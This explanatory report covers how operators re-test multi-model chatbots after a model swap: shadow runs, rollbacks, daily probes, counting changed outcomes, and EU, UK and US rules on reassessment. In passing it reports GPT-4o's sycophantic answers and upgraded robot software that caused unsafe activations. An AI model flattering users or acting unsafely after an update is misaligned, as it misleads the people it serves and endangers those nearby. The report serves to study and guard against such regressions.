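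Versions that passed went on to isolated trials and then a shadow run. The shadow run accounted for 40% of the detections at these two stages, including every case in which a new version retried its actions too often, a fault the isolated trials missed. By the last of six rounds of upgrades, installing every new version without checks led to unsafe activations in 60% of cases, compared with none under the full process. The checks may have reduced the number of tasks the arm completed. It completed 67.4% with the full process and 72.9% without it, though this difference could be chance. An arm that never upgraded completed 65.5%.

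The figure of 18 out of 24 is not an estimate for chatbots. Qin and colleagues designed the faults to break the properties that the screening measures, and a robot skill has a declared list of inputs and permissions that code can compare, whereas a summariser that drops an age limit has no such list. In another of their tests, with three sets of safety rules, the process caught every faulty version but also rejected some sound ones, and it rejected more of these under stricter rules. The finding most likely to apply to chatbots is that isolated tests miss faults that show up under live conditions.

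### Going back to the old system

Restoring the previous version, known as rolling back, takes time and can fail. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025 to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the system restored the old version in only about 80% of attempts when conditions changed after an upgrade. A real robot would probably do worse, because a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. It is therefore sensible to rehearse a rollback in advance.

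An operator who rolls back a model also has to restore everything that changed with it. The old embedding model needs its old index, and an old phrasing model may work poorly with a prompt rewritten for the new one. Thresholds and filters have to match too, because a mismatched pair can let through more unsafe content than either the old or the new system. The simplest protection is to give each tested combination of models, prompts, index, thresholds and code a single version number, and to switch only between whole combinations.

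The old combination also has to be kept up to date in case it is needed again. If the pharmacy withdraws a dangerous leaflet a week after the swap and deletes it only from the new index, rolling back would show users the leaflet again, much as the update to Grok brought back instructions that xAI had abandoned. Deletions and urgent safety rules therefore have to be applied to both systems. A rollback also won't undo everything the new system did. If the new summariser has shortened a customer's conversation and left out a rule, restoring the old summariser won't bring the rule back unless the software kept the original text.

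After a forced swap, an operator cannot go back to the old model once the provider has shut it down. An operator that replaces the GPT-5 mini snapshot on 9 December has one day to switch back. Replacing it a month earlier would leave time for a staged release while the old system is still available.

### When to test again

Badagi and colleagues recommend running every prompt's tests at least once a day, and again whenever a model or prompt changes or an incident occurs. They also recommend investigating any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% over seven days. This is a consultancy's advice, and no experiment supports the numbers. For the pharmacy chatbot, a cheaper schedule might look like this.

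| When | What to test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operator changes a model, prompt, index, threshold or connecting code | The regression set, then a staged release | The change waits until it passes |
| When a provider announces a retirement, or a model name starts to point to a new version | The old and replacement systems, side by side | The operator finishes while the old model is still available |
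| Every day | About 50 probe requests through the live system | Someone investigates unusual failures |
| Every week | A random sample of live answers and blocked drafts, read by people | New kinds of failure go into the regression set |
| Every three months | The full regression set, recent real requests, new attacks and a rehearsed rollback | The operator compares the results with those at launch |
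| After an incident | The stage at fault and the stages before it | The case goes into the regression set, which must catch it before the fix goes live |

Code can detect some of these events. OpenAI lets customers look up models' shutdown dates automatically, and the pipeline can log the model name returned with each answer. A change in ordinary code should also count as an event, since xAI attributed Grok's failure to one. A daily test would have helped little, because xAI's staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. Testing the live bot right after the update might have prevented most of the 16-hour failure.

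The right interval between tests depends on how much harm the operator can accept before it detects a change. If a silent change is equally likely at any time, the average wait until the next test is half the interval. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day and a change raises its leak rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, which adds ten leaks a day. Tests every three months would allow about 450 extra leaks on average, and daily tests about five. These figures assume that the first test after the change detects it, which is unlikely with only 50 requests.

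Live monitoring can catch some problems that the probe set misses, because it covers far more requests. GOV.UK Chat, for example, has automatic checks that flag possible safety and quality problems for people to review, according to the Government Digital Service. But such checks can miss the same problems as the filters, so the operator still needs the weekly sample and a way for users to report bad answers.

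### A small daily set of probes

A probe is a fixed request with a known acceptable outcome. For each guardrail, the daily set should include at least one request to block and a similar one to allow, so that it detects both a filter that has stopped working and one that blocks everything. The pharmacy could reuse the questions about a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old from its regression set, along with a long conversation that tests whether a rule survives a summary. The set can also include a few sentences for the embedding model, whose vectors can be compared with yesterday's without a judge. If they differ by more than rounding error, the model or the software around it has changed.

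The probes have to go through the live system, not a test copy, and should start new sessions at different times of day. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there, and probes sent in one session could all have missed the fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, even 50 separate sessions would have had only a 33% chance of including a misrouted one. One probe might resume a session from the day before, because Claude Code's memory bug appeared in sessions like that.

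Because models vary from run to run, staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounded for every failure. If each of 50 daily probes fails 1% of the time when nothing is wrong, at least one will fail on about 40% of days. An alarm that required three failures in a day would sound falsely about five times a year, and it would still have an 89% chance of sounding on the first day of a fault that raised the failure rate to 10%. It would usually miss a fault that raised the rate to 2%, so the operator also needs to watch the trend over several weeks. If a probe for a severe case, such as a child's dose, fails even once, someone should read the answer that day.

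### Counting changed outcomes

When the larger regression set runs again, one simple measure is how often the system now does something different. Abbas and colleagues define it as

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g maps each response to a type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In this invented example, the pharmacy runs 500 requests through two versions of its chatbot.

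| | New version answers | New version refers to a pharmacist | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 380 | 9 | 3 |
| Old version refers to a pharmacist | 10 | 70 | 1 |
| Old version refuses | 2 | 2 | 23 |

Both versions answered 392 requests, referred 81 and refused 27, so a dashboard of totals would show no change. But 27 of the 500 requests had a different outcome, which makes D 5.4%. Reviewers should start with the 12 requests that the old version referred or refused and the new one answered. These changes may be improvements, since the old version could have been too cautious. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a value above zero means there are cases to inspect, not necessarily that the new version has failed.

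Some of the 27 may also be due to chance. To find out how many to expect by chance, the operator can run the old version twice and calculate D between the two runs. Because D comes from the regression set, it doesn't show how many ordinary users would notice a difference.

The measure can't detect a change in what an answer contains. If the old version told a parent that a ten-year-old must not take the painkiller and the new one recommends a tablet, both count as answers and D doesn't change. It would also have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because flattering responses count as answers too. Abbas and colleagues therefore want separate scoring of whether answers are correct, and a fresh set of requests alongside the fixed one. *RADE* is a conceptual paper without an experiment, so it gives no threshold at which D should worry an operator.

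D also compares only consecutive versions. Ten updates that each change 1% of outcomes could together make nearly 10% of outcomes differ from those of the system that passed the launch test, even if each update looks minor. Saving the outcomes from launch lets the operator compare each new version with that system as well.

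## Who is obliged to re-test, and when

Few rules mention replacing a model. Most depend on whether a change is "substantial" or "significant", and on what the system is for. Suppose a supplier is about to retire the phrasing model in the pharmacy chatbot. The software company that built the chatbot (the integrator) has chosen a new model and wants to install it next month. The swap also affects the pharmacy chain that offers the chatbot to customers (the deployer).

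| Rules | Status | Does the swap require a new assessment? | Who does it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary assistant | Binding | No | Nobody | None for the swap itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if it is a "substantial modification", which is often unclear | The integrator, or whoever else makes the change | Updated technical documentation |
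| UK Online Safety Act | Binding on the services it covers | Yes, if the change is "significant" | The company that runs the service | Written risk assessment |
| English standards for AI in schools | Guidance | Yes, before release | The company that supplies the school | Risk assessment, with no set format for test results |
| US rules on medical devices | Binding on devices | Depends on the change and on any plan approved in advance | The manufacturer | Test results and device records |
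| US Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | It recommends one | Whoever adopts the Profile | Left to the organisation |

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of the system is the integrator rather than the model supplier, because the integrator puts the finished product on the market.

### An ordinary assistant under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU law. A chatbot that finds leaflets and opening hours is probably in neither group, in which case the Act doesn't require a new assessment when its phrasing model changes.

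Some duties still apply to the new version. The chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that the EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but not this duty. The integrator must also ensure that generated text carries a machine-readable mark. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, gave products on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. If the old model's supplier added the mark, the new model's output may lack it.

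The same regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered systems not designed for this purpose, if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban is unlikely to affect a text-only chatbot, but many newer models can also make images. An integrator that switches to one of these models and offers image generation needs to check its filters first.

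### When a swap is a "substantial modification"

If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device, and it would be high-risk if device law required an outside body to assess it. A bank's assistant that assessed customers' credit would be high-risk because of that purpose.

The high-risk duties will apply to the bank's assistant from 2 December 2027 and to the medical device from 2 August 2028. The original date for systems like the bank's was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

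Once the duties apply, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements for matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. It needs another after any substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the definition, which has two conditions:

1. The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan the change.
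2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

CERRE is a Brussels think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all have to follow the rules, gave support or input to this series of papers. In one of CERRE's examples, which is very close to the pharmacy's case, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE concludes that the swap's status depends on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on the question.

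The second condition is hard to apply without testing. A new phrasing model doesn't change the system's purpose, so the need for a new assessment depends on whether the model affects compliance. The integrator can't know that without comparing the old and new systems, so it needs test results even to justify skipping a new assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, sets a lower threshold: a new assessment is needed whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of software architecture. A recital helps to interpret the law but can't override it.

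Under the first condition, integrators can prepare for future swaps by describing them in the initial assessment, along with the tests that each new model must pass. How specific the description must be is unsettled. A separate exception, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, covers changes planned in advance for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It fits a swap poorly because the recital describes such systems as adapting automatically, whereas in a swap an engineer installs a different model.

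If the swap does count, the bank's integrator can carry out the new assessment itself. The medical device has to go through the procedure in device law, which may involve an outside body. Both may be able to reuse some earlier test results because, as CERRE explains, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This is risky in a multi-model system, since a new phrasing model can change the miss rate of a filter that nobody has touched.

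Even when a swap falls below the threshold, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor the system after sale, and describe relevant changes in its technical documentation, which they must keep for ten years. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

### Who becomes responsible for the new version

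Suppose the bank, rather than the integrator, selects the new model from a settings menu. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The bank would then be responsible for the conformity assessment. The integrator would have to give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The 2026 amendments added that list and made failure to cooperate an offence punishable by a fine.

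Silent updates fit this scheme badly because the supplier can change the model behind an undated name without the integrator or the bank doing anything. The integrator remains the provider and must still keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't clearly settle whether the supplier has modified the bank's system or only its own model.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose the bank's assistant goes on sale in 2026 and the supplier retires its phrasing model in 2028. The integrator has to replace the model to keep the product working, and the replacement might end the exemption and make every high-risk duty apply at once. The original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification",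 so it is just as unclear whether a model swap qualifies. An integrator should decide how it would classify a forced swap well before the supplier announces one.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 sets the clearest duty to reassess a service before changing it, but many assistants fall outside the Act. It covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites, according to the Department for Education's guidance *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026. A chatbot that answers one customer at a time from the pharmacy's own leaflets does neither. Ministers announced plans in early 2026 to bring more chatbots under the Act, so operators should check what it currently covers.

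Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot also searches the web. Before making a significant change to any aspect of the service's design or operation, the company that controls the service must carry out a further "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also reassess the risks to them. These duties apply to it even if another company supplies the model. It must keep a written record of how it did each assessment and what it found.

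The Act does not define "significant". In its guidance, Ofcom, the regulator, suggests considering whether the change alters the risks previously identified, reaches many users or vulnerable ones, or makes existing safety measures less effective. A new phrasing model could easily meet the last criterion if the service relies on the model's refusals to keep illegal content out of its answers. A compressed copy of the same model might not, but the company would need some evidence to conclude that.

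The duty is to assess risk, not specifically to test, so a company could write a plausible assessment without sending any questions through the new system. But Ofcom's guidance includes product testing results among the evidence a service can use, and an assessment of a model swap without test results would be hard to defend as sufficient.

### The standards for AI in English schools

If the integrator sold a similar assistant to schools in England as a homework tutor, the Department for Education's product safety standards would apply to the swap. Under those standards, developers should "sufficiently test new versions or models of the product" before release. "Models" here may mean product models rather than AI models, but a tutor with a new phrasing model is a new version either way.

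These standards are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself an offence. They can still affect sales, because schools may use them to decide what to buy. They also refer to laws that bind suppliers, including data protection law and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005.

The department expects the supplier that deals with the school to answer for the whole product, even where a company further up the supply chain has to meet a standard. The filtering must work as "a complete solution" and stay effective throughout a conversation and across several languages. Checking this requires an end-to-end test. The supplier should also assess the product's risks, record prompts and responses, and review the stated purpose when it adds features or modifies the product. But the standards don't specify a number of test cases, a pass mark or an interval between tests.

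They do contain requirements that a general safety test would miss. A tutor should give hints before full solutions and avoid phrases such as "I think" that suggest a person is replying. A new model might refuse every dangerous request and still fail both requirements, because it follows them less reliably than the old model did with the same prompt. The supplier can write a few regression tests for each requirement, such as one in which a pupil asks for the answer to an equation without attempting it.

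### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for dealing with expected changes. Manufacturers normally need to submit a new application before selling a medical device with some kinds of changes. Since 2022, US law has let them include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on what to put in a plan for AI devices in December 2024, but that guidance is not binding.

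An ordinary customer assistant isn't a medical device, but suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends doses to individual patients and the FDA regulates it as one. The chatbot's plan might look like this.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Invented entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its limits | Move to a named later version of the same phrasing model, with the same users, leaflets and purpose |
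| Modification protocol | Test data, methods, pass marks and the release procedure | No dangerous answer in 3,000 different dose questions, then a staged release with the old system ready |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together | Results with the current filter and with the planned one, compared with the system the FDA first authorised |

The comparison with the original device helps guard against gradual drift. The impact assessment must also cover how the planned changes affect one another, which is useful for a pipeline where both the filter and the phrasing model may change.

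The FDA wants a plan to list specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so an entry such as "the best model available at the time" would probably be too vague. A manufacturer that rents its model may struggle to be specific, because the supplier may not have built the replacement yet. If the new model falls short of a pass mark, the manufacturer can't install it under the plan, even if the supplier is about to withdraw the old one.

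A change approved for one component can also affect the others in ways the approval didn't cover. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, using that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor improves its model for elderly patients under a change plan declared in advance, and the alarm system then receives scores unlike those in its own tests. It may now perform worse, though neither system has undergone a substantial modification when judged alone. The AI Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for reassessing the combination. On the related question of classification, the law firm Arthur Cox says draft Commission guidelines would treat interconnected systems as high-risk if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

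For American companies outside regulated sectors, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the closest official advice. It lists "value chain and component integration" among twelve risks of generative AI, because a company may be unable to trace or properly vet parts from other suppliers. It suggests keeping an inventory of outside suppliers, monitoring their systems in use, preparing for failures, and reassessing risks when a third-party model serves a use that the first tests didn't cover. It doesn't explicitly mention replacing a model in the same role, but the same reasoning applies. The Profile is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

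### What each company can see

All these duties depend on the responsible company being able to find out what changed, but in practice each company sees only part of it. The model supplier knows how it trained the new model and its own test results, but not its customers' prompts, documents and filters. The integrator knows the prompts and filters, and the deployer sees the questions, answers and complaints, but neither can look inside the model. CERRE points out that a supplier with many customers may find it impossible to monitor how they all use its system, and that the AI Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider.

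The Act partly addresses this through contracts. For high-risk systems, the integrator and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the integrator needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) stresses the breadth of this duty, which covers suppliers of tools, services and components as well as models. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. The duty doesn't cover ordinary assistants, so their operators have to negotiate for the help they need or choose a supplier that already offers it.

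**Notice of changes** should cover new model versions and changes to the software around the model, including the supplier's filters. Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025 came from changes to its servers, so a clause limited to model versions wouldn't have covered them. The integrator should have to give the deployer the same notice. With such a clause and a log of notices, NEDA and Cass would have had less to dispute about Tessa.

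Under **version pinning**, the supplier should give the customer a dated version of every model it provides, including the embedding model and the filter, and promise not to change it except for urgent security or legal reasons. The supplier should report any such change at once.

The old model needs to stay available alongside its replacement for as long as the customer's tests take. Suppose the pharmacy's integrator needs one week to save the old system's outputs, three to run and grade the regression set, two for a shadow run and four for a staged release, a total of 70 days. With Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice, even an integrator that started on the day of the notice might lose the old model during the staged release. OpenAI's usual six months' notice would be enough.

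Access to test results is most useful when the supplier breaks them down by type of failure and language, and lists known regressions. The contract should also let the operator send harmful test questions, since some suppliers' terms forbid them. Without that permission, the operator may be unable to test its own guardrails properly.

A small pharmacy can't rewrite a large model supplier's standard terms. Its integrator may have more influence, and even an integrator that can't change the terms can compare published notice periods before choosing a model.

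### The case against heavier duties

The most obvious objection to requiring more tests is cost. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the AI Act's compliance burden had proved heavier than expected, and blamed late standards and slow national preparations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act itself demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only postponed the problem.

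Much of the expense, though, comes from documentation and formal procedures, and a duty to test need not include all of these. Running a saved regression set on a new model is fairly cheap once the set exists. A rule could require this after every swap and reserve the full assessment for cases where the results miss a set limit or the change alters the system's purpose. This would address the complaint about testing after a swap, though not the broader objections to the high-risk regime as a whole.

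A more serious worry is that re-testing can delay security fixes. If a flaw in a filter lets through ten unacceptable answers a day, a two-week assessment of the repair allows 140 more. The Department for Education asks suppliers to install fixes promptly and to test new versions sufficiently before release, but doesn't explain how to balance the two. One solution is an emergency route, in which the operator tests the severe cases, installs the fix and completes the other tests within a few days. EU product guidance is also more lenient towards software updates that don't affect compliance, which may count as maintenance. The delay matters little for planned swaps, because most model retirements come with weeks or months of notice.

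Small deployers have the strongest objection to a strict duty to re-test. A pharmacy with three branches has no test team, and such a duty might push it towards the largest suppliers or stop it from using AI at all. The AI Act already offers smaller companies simpler documentation, quality systems scaled to their size, and lower limits on fines. Most of the duty could also fall on the integrator. If a full test costs £20,000 and the integrator has 200 customers, the cost is £100 each. Each pharmacy would then need only a short check with its own documents, which the integrator can't do unless it has those documents. The English school standards already divide the work in roughly this way.

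Heavier duties could also make systems less safe by discouraging upgrades. CERRE warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would have this effect, and recommends excluding routine changes. The danger is real because a new model may refuse more harmful requests than the old one, and the exemption for older systems already rewards companies for leaving a design alone. But excluding every small change would let a system drift far from the version that was assessed. As a compromise, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. CERRE concedes that this would add some cost. An operator that has kept its launch results and regression set could do most of the check by running the set on the current system and comparing the results with those from launch.
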